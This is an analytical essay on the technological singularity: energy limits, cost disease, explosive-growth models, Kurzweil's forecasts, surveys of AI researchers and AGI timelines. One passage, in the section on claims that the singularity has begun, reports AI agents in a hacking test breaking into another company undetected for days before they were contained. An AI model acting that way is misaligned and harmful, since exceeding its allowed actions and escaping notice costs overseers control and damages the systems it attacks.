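Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, so today's 20 terawatts hardly matter. At 30% growth a year, however, the heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 1,220 terawatts, when

20 × 1.3^t = 1,220, which gives t = ln(61)/ln(1.3) ≈ 15.7 years.

At 3% growth, it would take about 139 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take only six.

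Releasing heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would add about 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. This is roughly 60% of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and it would eventually warm the planet by around 2°C. After about 17 more years of 30% annual growth, people would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

The limit applies to energy sources that release heat the Earth's surface would not otherwise have received, or would have received only very slowly. These include coal, oil, gas, nuclear fission, fusion and solar power beamed down from space. The limit mostly doesn't apply to solar panels on the ground, wind turbines or dams, which use energy that sunlight has already delivered. Dark panels on pale sand do add a little heat, because they absorb some light that the sand would have reflected. For very large amounts of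 energy, fusion is therefore worse than ground-based solar power in this respect.

Solar power eventually runs short of space instead. In a sunny place, a 20% efficient panel produces about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Panels would have to cover about 30 million square kilometres, an area the size of Africa, to supply 1,220 terawatts.

More efficient use of energy delays both limits. In recent decades, the world has got about 2% more output from each unit of energy every year. If that continued while output grew by 30% a year, the heat would reach 1% after about 17 years instead of 16. If efficiency improved by 10% a year, it would take about 25. Computing has improved far more. A desktop computer needs roughly a ten-trillionth of the energy per calculation that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used in the 1940s. But chemistry sets a minimum for the energy needed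 to make iron from ore, and good steelworks already use no more than about three times that minimum.

Erdil and Besiroglu also use sunlight to estimate how much the economy could grow, concluding that energy use could rise about a thousandfold. They put current use at 40 terawatts, about twice the real figure, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 44,000 terawatts, about a quarter of the real figure. With more accurate numbers, energy use could rise nearly 9,000-fold. Either way, explosive growth could last for a decade or two before a lack of energy stopped it, and by then the economy could be more than fifty times its present size.

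### Tasks that machines can't do

Labour for certain tasks might run out long before energy does. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time today as it did two centuries ago. The players earn much more, though, because they could take better-paid jobs elsewhere, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called cost disease, in the 1960s.

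In a small economy with 100 workers, 90 make goods and 10 look after children. People always want goods and childcare in the same proportion, and machines can help only with making goods. The table shows what happens as the goods workers become more productive.

| Goods made per hour of work | Total output | Share of workers in childcare |
|---|---|---|
| As today | As today | 10% |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% |
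| 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100% |

Even if workers could produce unlimited goods per hour, output could only rise tenfold, because every worker would then be looking after children. A tenfold rise over eight years would mean average growth of 33% a year, which counts as explosive, while the same rise over thirty years would mean 8% a year. Cost disease therefore limits how far the economy can grow, but whether the growth is explosive depends on how quickly people automate everything else.

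Binder replies to the objection with the same arithmetic. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, and he expects someone to have automated the last task by then.

The limit is also higher if people change what they buy. Suppose that whenever childcare doubles in price relative to goods, families buy about 40% more goods for each hour of childcare. In the model Erdil and Besiroglu use, output could then rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold, with the same 10% of tasks left to people. If a quarter of tasks were left to people and families were less willing to switch, output could rise only eightfold. Their main evidence on switching comes from how easily American firms replace workers with machines, which may be a poor guide to how readily parents would let a machine care for their children.

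Cost disease also affects measured growth, because statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it. If goods became so cheap that they made up only a tenth of spending, doubling their output in a year would raise measured output by only about 7 to 10%. An industrial explosion could therefore produce vast numbers of robots and houses without official growth ever reaching 30%. For this reason, Binder forecasts tonnes and kilowatt-hours and doesn't try to convert them into GDP, the standard measure of a country's output.

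### The case for and against explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth. One is that a model which treats AI workers as a kind of machine can be written as

Y = A·K^β,

where Y is output, A is technology, K is the stock of machines and β measures how much extra machines add. If β is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Output also pays for research, which improves A. Past data suggest that each doubling of research effort brings about 0.32 of a doubling in A. Growth accelerates if β plus 0.32 is more than 1, so β only has to exceed 0.68. Copying a factory should roughly double its output, which would put β near 1. A shortage of something nobody can make more of, such as land, would lower it.

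The second argument doesn't need any progress in technology. If an AI that can replace a worker is cheap enough, companies can expand the workforce quickly just by buying more AIs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at about $15,000, assuming that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain and that the brain does 10^15 operations per second. At that price, a society that saved 20% of its income could grow explosively. If the brain does ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000, and the society would have to save all of its income to grow that way. However, chips keep getting cheaper. When Erdil and Besiroglu were writing, the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall from $150,000 to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

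The third argument is that automating most tasks could cause a one-time jump in output large enough to count as explosive growth for a few years, even if growth slowed afterwards.

They consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources, slow automation, AI that doesn't reliably do what people want, and errors in official statistics. They think it unlikely that any of these five would prevent explosive growth. On regulation, they note that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s, but smugglers got both out anyway. Binder likewise expects that if one country banned the robots, another would allow them and become much richer. This is a good argument that one country's ban wouldn't stop the technology from spreading, but it is less convincing as an argument that regulation wouldn't delay growth, because countries with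 every reason to want cheap electricity still made nuclear power slow and expensive to build.

For scarce resources, they also make a rougher estimate from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the early days of farming, and in that time one major obstacle appeared, when population stopped growing along with output. From this they estimate a 40% chance that another obstacle would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. They settle on a much lower figure, partly because existing evidence puts β well above 0.68, and partly because a fast-growing AI workforce could produce explosive growth for a while even if the objection were right.

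As with Vinge's four routes, several objections that are each unlikely to hold can together be serious, but not if they all depend on the same underlying fact. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that some of their objections do overlap in this way, because they depend on how easily people can replace one task with another. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Since those are the odds of both events happening, they must think explosive growth is more likely than not if the automation happens.

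That seems high for models that nobody has tested under anything like these conditions. Economists developed them to explain growth of a few per cent a year in economies where people did the work. The models do show that explosive growth would require only machines that can replace nearly all workers at a reasonable cost. But we can't use growth models to tell whether such machines are possible within a few decades, because that is a question about AI and robotics.

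### Nordhaus's tests

Some statistics should start to move before such a change. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for these signs. In one of his examples, described in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, labour stays constant while technology makes capital 10% more effective each year. Growth nevertheless accelerates, because capital gradually does a larger share of the work.

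Very fast growth happens only if capital can replace labour easily enough. If computing halves in price and companies buy 1.6 times as much, they spend less on it than before, and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. If they buy 2.4 times as much, they spend about a fifth more, and computing gradually comes to dominate the economy. Nordhaus tested which of these was happening, along with several related trends. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of his six tests every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*.

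| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Ambiguous | Not tested |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Yes, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Not tested |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but over 100 years away | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
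| Official statistics miss a growing part of productivity | No | Not tested |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Two of the six tests in his paper were positive. Futurism reported two of seven, so an earlier version of the paper seems to have had one more test.

The Stanford researchers have added other measures, for a total of twelve. In July 2026, two showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. One of the four, the inflation-adjusted interest rate on safe loans, had been neutral in an earlier edition. This rate should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they have less reason to save.

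The two strong results are less dramatic than they sound. The researchers count a result as strong evidence if it falls in the top 5% of the range they would expect had the measure's trend been flat since 2010. Both strong measures, the share of income that goes to capital and the share of software and research in the capital stock, were rising long before modern AI. Six of the twelve measures show at least mild evidence, while chance alone would produce about two or three. But several of the six track closely related things, so they aren't six separate pieces of evidence.

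One of the neutral results is more relevant to the industrial explosion. The researchers estimate the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. This share would be 100% if machines made electronics without any human help, from the mine to the shop, but it has been flat or falling slightly.

Commenters in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* questioned how much we can learn from such tests. One pointed out that Nordhaus relies on fairly little short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. His estimate of 100 years also assumes that slow trends will stay slow. If Binder is right, most of these measures would barely change until AI could do nearly all human work, and then change within a few years. The tests are therefore better at detecting a transformation that has begun than at predicting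 one.

### Output, productivity and use of AI in 2026

The Stanford tracker reports that American output growth was around its historical average in mid-2026 and that productivity growth showed no break from recent levels. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a more optimistic view, that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 because companies were starting to benefit from AI. On this view, productivity follows a J-shaped curve. Companies first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, which makes them look less productive, and the gains come later.

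Both assessments could be right, because a year of good growth may not stand out from normal variation. American productivity also grew by nearly 3% a year for about a decade from the mid-1990s, when companies were adopting computers and the internet. Even if AI has restored that rate, growth would have to become about ten times faster to count as explosive.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a survey in which 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that two more recent surveys found use still rising towards 50%, while another found a decline. American companies use AI more than companies elsewhere but expect little increase, while companies in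 Britain, Germany and Australia expect to use it more.

Widespread use of AI can have a small effect on output. If 41% of workers saved 5% of their time and used it productively, output would rise once, by about 2%. For AI to produce explosive growth, it would have to do most of the work itself, and these surveys measure how many people use it as a tool.

Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that by 2040 the economy would grow so much that America's debts and pension costs would look trivial. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that more than half of that period has passed and asks whether any of this feels true. The American economy has grown by about half since 2005. To reach even ten times its 2005 size by 2040, it would now have to grow by about 14% a year.

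### Would everyone be rich?

Economic growth can leave workers richer or poorer, depending on how income is divided. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. Automation then raises output to 1,000. If the workers' share falls to 8%, they earn 80, more than before, while the owners earn 920. If the workers' share falls to 3%, they earn 30, half of what they earned before.

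If robots made goods cheap, even a worker who earned less money might live better. But land wouldn't get cheaper for that reason, and neither would services that people still had to provide. And someone with no wage, savings or benefits couldn't buy even very cheap goods.

Capital can have many owners. Pension funds, for example, own shares on behalf of millions of people. Governments can also tax profits. In the example, a 10% tax on output would raise 100, more than all the wages people earned before automation. Explosive growth would make it much easier to support everyone, but a government would still have to collect the tax and spend it on them.

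Binder worries that governments would have less reason to look after their citizens. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. With robots in the factories and the army, a state could ignore its people, as a country that lives off its oil can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also treats extreme concentration of power as a separate danger that people need to prepare for, even if AI does what its owners want.

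Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and he thinks this would be possible within about a decade of full automation. Ending extreme poverty would take far less. World output per person is already around twenty times the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day, but about 800 million people still live below that line.

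## Are the parts arriving together?

Statisticians measure economic growth every quarter, so we can see that explosive growth hasn't started. Most other components have no official statistics, but we can check whether they arrive when people predicted they would. Ray Kurzweil's predictions are the best place to start, because he has dated them separately since the 1980s and many of the dates have passed.

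### Kurzweil's dated forecasts

Most of the forecasts in the table come from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The two about lifespan and income come from a 2001 essay, and the one about chess from a book he wrote in the 1980s.

| Component | Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | A computer beats the world chess champion | By 1998 | Came true in 1997 |
| AI | Speech recognition and machine translation work in ordinary conversation | 2019 | Came true at about the right time |
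| AI | Computers pass the Turing test and reach AGI | By 2029 | Not due yet |
| Computing | A machine costing $4,000 in 1999 money matches the brain, at 20 million billion calculations a second | 2019 | Far short |
| Nanotechnology | Lattices of carbon nanotubes are a common kind of computer circuit | 2019 | Wrong, since chips still use silicon |
| Virtual reality | Fully convincing artificial touch is widely available | 2019 | Wrong |
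| Lifespan | Medicine adds more than a year to life every year | 2011 | Wrong |
| Income | The US economy can grow by more than 3.5% a year | From about 2002 | Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, up to 2024 |

Kurzweil (2010) argues in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that the computing power people can buy for a given price has grown along a smooth curve for 110 years, through two world wars and the Great Depression. He also thinks the rate of growth is increasing. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the predictions of several famous futurists, replies that the evidence for this acceleration depends heavily on a single data point from before silicon chips. Luu adds that when Kurzweil was writing, engineers already expected the gains to shrink, and lecturers taught this to undergraduates.

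In 2019, an Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000 could do about 11 trillion calculations a second. Kurzweil had forecast that a computer costing roughly $6,000 in 2019 dollars would do about 1,800 times as many. Specialised chips narrow the gap, especially for the rough arithmetic that AI models use, but closing a 1,800-fold gap takes almost eleven doublings. Speech recognition and translation therefore arrived without the cheap brain-scale computers he expected alongside them. People use these services over the internet, and much of the computing happens in data centres.

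Part of the 2029 forecast may have come true early. The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* describes a 2025 study in which people who chatted with GPT-4.5 for five minutes took it for the human more than half the time. Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires a much harder version, in which each judge interviews the machine for two hours.

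### Who graded the predictions?

Kurzweil graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. Admirers still quote the resulting 86% success rate, which counts the first two groups as successes. Other graders have given him much lower scores.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, the figures were 30% and 57%. The predictions for 2019 did worse, with volunteers rating 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Luu checked a different list, from Wikipedia, and put the accuracy at 7%.

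The grades differ so much partly because many of the predictions are vague. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted this as correct in 2010, when people clipped music players to their sleeves and carried phones in their pockets. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers, so that most portable computers had no keyboard, as he had predicted. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also discusses how hard his predictions are to score.

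The total also depends on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that cars would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, but wondered why the second half should earn a separate point when it was so easy to predict. A futurist could raise his score by adding more easy predictions.

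Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, still found his predictions surprisingly good, although they thought his assessment of himself was very inaccurate. That seems fair, because many of the predictions are too specific to get right often by guessing. Getting even 30% right is respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead.

The pattern of Kurzweil's mistakes matters more than their number for judging whether the predicted outcomes stand or fall together. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* had the impression that his software forecasts had turned out much better than those about hardware and biology, and the grades for his 2019 predictions partly support this. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five predictions, all about virtual reality or simulated touch, and marked all five false. If a single force were advancing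 every technology at the same pace, his errors would be spread more evenly across them.

People's choices also affected whether the predictions came true. Two of them were that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. Both were false that year but came true for a while in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The technology had been ready for years, but people had preferred to meet in person.

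### The moving date for longer life

Kurzweil has kept the same date for AGI since 1999, as he told Science Friday when his 2024 book came out. But he has moved his date for escape velocity, when medicine starts to outpace ageing. In 2001 he predicted it for 2011, and by 2016 he had changed that to 2029. *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he gave 2032.

Luu complains that Kurzweil pushes this date back by more than one year per year. That was true between 2001 and 2016, when the date moved back 18 years in 15. It has moved only three years since then, and 2032 lies within the range of 2029 to 2035 he gives in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. His forecast has become more stable, but he still has no successes to support it. In 2009, he claimed that technology could rejuvenate him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. He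 turned 76 that year, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, the critical book chapter about him, notes that the plan doesn't seem to have worked.

Kurzweil's own figures suggest that progress in extending life has slowed. In 2001, he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life every year. Luu points out that the real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that poorer countries catching up accounted for much of the worldwide gain. In April 2026, Kurzweil said that people now get back four months for each year that passes. If the two statements describe the same thing, the gain fell by about a third over 25 years in which he expected it to more than double.

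In 2016, Kurzweil expected both AGI and longevity escape velocity in 2029. Even he now expects them three years apart.

### The missing income

Kurzweil's 2001 essay is unusual because it gives a figure for economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that he left the key paragraph out of later reprints. In his 2024 book, he concedes that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, despite the new information technology.

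He explains this by arguing that official statistics leave out free products. He estimates that the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 was worth $287 billion, valued at the minimum wage, and that all social media were worth over $1 trillion to their users. American output that year was about $21 trillion. Adding the whole trillion would raise output by about 5%, which would add roughly 0.3 percentage points to annual growth if the benefit built up over fifteen years. Growth would then have averaged about 2.3% a year instead of 2%, still well below 3.5%.

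Other free products would add more, so this doesn't refute his explanation. But if he is right, the wealth expected from AI could also take a form that GDP doesn't measure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that governments couldn't use such wealth to pay their debts, because they can't easily tax the enjoyment of a free app. Better lives and higher measured income would then be separate components, since people's lives could improve without their measured income rising.

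### Sixteen years after AGI

Kurzweil predicts AGI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He allows the sixteen years between them for connecting brains to computers, according to a summary of a podcast interview with him (Ray Data Co, 2024).

He expects the connection to come in stages. In April 2026, he said that by the early 2030s, brains and AI would be so closely combined that people would find it hard to tell where a thought came from. In the mid to late 2030s, AI would enter the brain without surgery.

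So the forecaster who did most to popularise the bundle of predictions doesn't expect its parts to arrive together. If AGI arrived in 2029, as he predicts, that would support his forecasts about AI, but it would be weak evidence for the implants, which depend on surgery, safety trials and whether healthy people want them.

### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

One person's record is weak evidence of whether the parts are linked in general. A better approach is to ask many people how likely one part is if another has already arrived, as the research group AI Impacts has done for a few of the parts.

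Its 2022 survey received 738 replies from researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 17% of those it contacted. It asked them to assume that human-level machine intelligence exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of reaching that level. For technology worldwide improving about ten times as fast within the same period, the median estimate was 80%.

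In a 2016 survey, the median probabilities for the first two years after human-level AI were much lower, at 10% for vastly better machines and 20% for the tenfold speed-up. The typical researcher therefore expected these changes to follow human-level AI, but probably not immediately. Respondents to both surveys also thought faster technological progress was more likely than vastly superhuman machines. This makes sense if large numbers of human-level machines could be enough to speed up research.

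AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion. In the survey's version, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2022 and 2023, slightly over half of those who answered gave the argument at least an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. Good's certainty that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen is a minority view among researchers, as is outright rejection of the argument.

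Because these questions are conditional, they are more useful than most for testing whether the predicted outcomes would arrive together. However, they treat "technology" as one thing. A respondent who expected software to improve a hundred times as fast and medicine twice as fast would have to give a single answer. The respondents were also AI researchers, who know more about AI than about factories or clinical trials.

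The answers also depend on wording. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Other participants estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their 50% date was 2116. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. If wording can move a date by 69 years, a difference between dates from two surveys may not reflect a real gap between two events.

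### Dates for AGI

Forecasters on the website Metaculus give separate dates for a weaker and a stronger kind of AGI. The weaker kind has to pass tests such as a university entrance exam in mathematics, a conversation test and an old video game. The stronger kind has to pass a longer conversation test and harder exams, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The gap between the dates therefore depends partly on when forecasters expect robots to be able to do this.

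Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, gives the dates as of February 2026 as February 2028 for the weaker kind and July 2033 for the stronger one. By late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The weaker date had moved six months later and the stronger one nine months earlier, so the gap shrank from almost five and a half years to a little over four.

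A four-year gap between the medians doesn't mean that the second kind is forecast to follow the first by four years. Suppose there are only three possible futures, all equally likely.

| Future | Weaker AGI | Stronger AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| C | 2033 | 2034 | 1 year |
| Median | 2028 | 2034 | 1 year |

The median dates are six years apart, although the gap is one year in two of the three futures. To find out what gap forecasters expect, we have to ask them about it directly. Metaculus asks in another question how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligence. That question is conditional on weak AGI arriving, as it should be, but it doesn't cover energy, growth or ageing.

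Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions, have generally expected AGI later. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, they gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of that tournament, reports that they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists.

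The institute published newer forecasts in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its panel of experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. An expert who held both median views would therefore give AGI only half of 80%, or a 40% chance, by 2050. The assumption that this happens before 2100 is only about when AGI comes, and doesn't help us estimate what comes with it.

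The panel's AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it doesn't need a robot. Metaculus's AGI must be able to assemble a model car. The panel still expects its AGI more than a decade later than Metaculus forecasters expect theirs, so the two groups disagree about far more than definitions.

AGI could also exist for years before most people notice its effects. A company that adopts new software today needs technicians and security experts. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that an AGI could do their work, install itself and train the staff, which could shorten this delay. The main argument for a longer delay is regulation, and the essay considers that argument very strong. A law that keeps AI out of hospitals wouldn't slow its use in advertising, so the delay would probably differ between industries.

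### Forecasting each part separately

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) comes closest to giving a number for each of the singularity's predicted outcomes. Ren and Khoja work for an organisation that builds tests for AI, and they expect faster progress than most forecasters do.

| Prediction | Deadline | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace a remote office worker | End of 2027 | 65% | None |
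| Robots build a habitable house unaided | End of 2033 | 75% | None |
| Factories have made over a billion general-purpose robots | End of 2035 | 60% | None |
| World output doubles within four years | End of 2040 | 75% | None |
| Energy use exceeds 100 times today's | End of 2040 | 40% | None |
| A therapy substantially slows or reverses ageing | Before 2040 | 75% | Humanity survives |

The table shows that Ren and Khoja don't expect every part to arrive together. They give a 75% chance that output doubles in four years and a 40% chance that energy use rises a hundredfold, so the chance of the first without the second must be at least 35%. The chance of both happening along with a billion robots is at most 40%. It would be 18% if the three were independent, but Ren and Khoja call their questions "quite correlated", so their own estimate would presumably be higher.

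The two predictions for 2040 also require different growth rates. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, which is extraordinary but below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Energy use would have to grow by about 36% a year to rise a hundredfold in the fifteen years to 2040. It would then be around 2,000 terawatts, and if fusion plants supplied it, waste heat would become a serious problem.

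The ageing prediction is easier to fulfil than it sounds, because it doesn't require anyone to live longer. A therapy counts if it lowers the average biological age of at least 100 people by ten years, as measured by biomarkers, and improves at least two signs of health by 25% without serious side effects.

Ren and Khoja make a few predictions conditional on human survival, and one, about capturing the Sun's energy with a swarm of satellites, conditional on people deciding to try. None are conditional on AGI, so we can't tell how much their 75% for ageing depends on AI. They might give 80% with superhuman AI and 20% without it, which would mean the two are closely linked, or 76% and 70%, which would mean they are almost independent. Asking for both numbers would be a simple improvement.

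Some of their predictions about computer work are already ahead of schedule. They gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027, AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. In February 2026, the research organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about twelve hours. They also gave a 70% chance that people or machines would solve at least four of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The Poincaré conjecture has been solved and the Riemann proof has been certified, so two more solutions would be enough, or one if the disputed Navier–Stokes result counts.

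Nobody can yet say whether the physical predictions will also come true early, because the first is due in 2033. So far, forecasters have tended to make opposite mistakes about the two kinds of progress. Wesney cites an analysis in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests between 2022 and 2025. People who predicted self-driving cars mostly expected them too soon.

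### The claim that it has already begun

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collects the best-known claims about the singularity from 2026. Altman said in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added that he had been waiting for this his whole life. Musk had been making the same claim since January. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said more cautiously that we are standing in the "foothills".

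On 22 November, after the Riemann proof was announced, Musk went further and declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista notes that he didn't name the model he meant or offer specific evidence in the post.

The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus had already objected that none of these men had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he therefore goes through several definitions and argues that today's AI meets none of them. To test AI against Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, he uses ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize. By his count, AI could do no more than two of the ten.

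The count predates the Riemann proof. One of the tasks is to turn mathematicians' proofs into a form that software can check, so he might now give a higher number. But the proof doesn't help AI write prize-winning novels, and a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity would have to do all ten tasks easily.

Marcus also denies that technology has escaped human control, since people can still switch it off. His example is from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. He calls it a drill that a person started, with the usual safeguards switched off. The point about safeguards is fair, but people can't stop an attack they haven't noticed. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and according to its technical report, OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI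 then contained them and later paused some of its training, so this was a temporary failure of control.

His evidence from the job market is weaker. Some employers have begun hiring again after boasting that AI let them cut staff, which suggests they overestimated the AI. But companies might also hire more people because AI makes each employee more productive, so the new hiring doesn't measure how capable the AI is.

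### Scoring the definitions

The table gives a verdict on each definition at the end of 2026.

| Definition of the singularity | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines match people at every kind of task | Not met | AI excels at some mathematics and programming, but robots lack many skills of an ordinary child |
| AI research speeds itself up | Partly met | AI does a growing share of the research, but people still set the goals, and nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself |
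| Nobody can predict what comes next | Not testable | Its supporters haven't specified how bad forecasts must get, or over what period |
| People merge with machines | Not met | Implants help some patients, but nobody's thinking takes place mostly in a computer |
| Technology escapes human control | Not met | AI agents have broken rules, but companies can still stop them |
| World output grows by 30% a year | Not met | It grows by about 3% a year |

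Altman's case is strongest under the second definition. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February. But people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers, according to Axios. Altman is arguably right if the first acceleration counts as the singularity, though Hassabis's "foothills" is more accurate if the acceleration has to continue without much human help.

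Someone could test the third definition by asking the same forecasters every January what AI will be able to do by December, then checking whether their errors grow from year to year. A steady rise would suggest that the period we can forecast is getting shorter. This would only test predictions about the near future, though, and Vinge's point was about the world after superhuman minds exist.

A loose enough definition of merging would change that verdict to "met". In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil says putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done" and is a way of expanding who we are. By that standard, people began merging with their tools when they invented writing. His 2024 definition, which involves adding layers of virtual neurons to the brain, is much more demanding.

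In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be you. If she is right, two of Kurzweil's promises conflict. Someone who enhanced her brain to live for centuries might end her life by doing so, while medicine that slowed her ageing would carry no such risk. People who want to live longer would then have good reason to hope that ageing ends without the merger.

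The definition based on growth may get an early test. Around the start of 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation quoted Musk's forecast of double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about mid-2027. Its analyst fitted a simple statistical model to recent American growth. A single quarter at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the model's 99% prediction range, but a quarter at 5% would not. A 10% quarter wouldn't count if it were a rebound from a slump.

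### What cars and robots show about general intelligence

In his reply to Musk about self-driving cars, LeCun added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that robots still can't match what an untrained eight-year-old can do. His examples suggest that "general intelligence" is made up of separate abilities. A system can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis without being able to clear a table. People's abilities also vary, so someone can be good at chess and bad at drawing, but the differences between an AI system's abilities are far larger.

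The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this pattern in the 1980s. It is easier to build machines that do things people find hard, such as long calculations, than machines that do what toddlers do without thinking. He thought this was because evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we aren't very good at it. How hard a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, so a machine that can prove a difficult theorem may still lack skills that look easier to us.

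LeCun's examples are less clear-cut than they look. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, and many human drivers would struggle in a blizzard. A 17-year-old has had seventeen years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson, so the 20 hours are only the last part of the training. Laws, liability and cost can also keep a capable car off the road. Still, a driverless taxi that works only in certain areas is less versatile than an ordinary driver, who can rent a car and drive it in an unfamiliar country.

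People who agree with Musk can reply that uneven progress is temporary, because AI's abilities will pass the human level one after another. Suppose AI passes people at mathematics in 2026, at driving anywhere in 2031 and at housework in 2036. Until 2036, critics can always find something that a child does better. After that they can't, and the order in which the abilities arrived no longer matters much.

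There is some evidence that the parts are arriving together. Critics once treated the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test as a sign of what AI lacked, but Wesney notes that scores then rose from under 10% to over 90% in less than two years. AI that is good at programming can also help engineers write better software for robots, so progress in one area could speed up progress in another.

Puzzles are easier for a machine to learn than housework because a computer can attempt millions of them in a day at little cost. A robot that practises on real dishes breaks some, and it can't wash them much faster than a person does. Simulations help, but only as far as they resemble a real kitchen. Marcus thinks intelligence has many dimensions, and that AI has progressed a lot on some and little on others. He doubts our descendants will pick out a single moment as the singularity.

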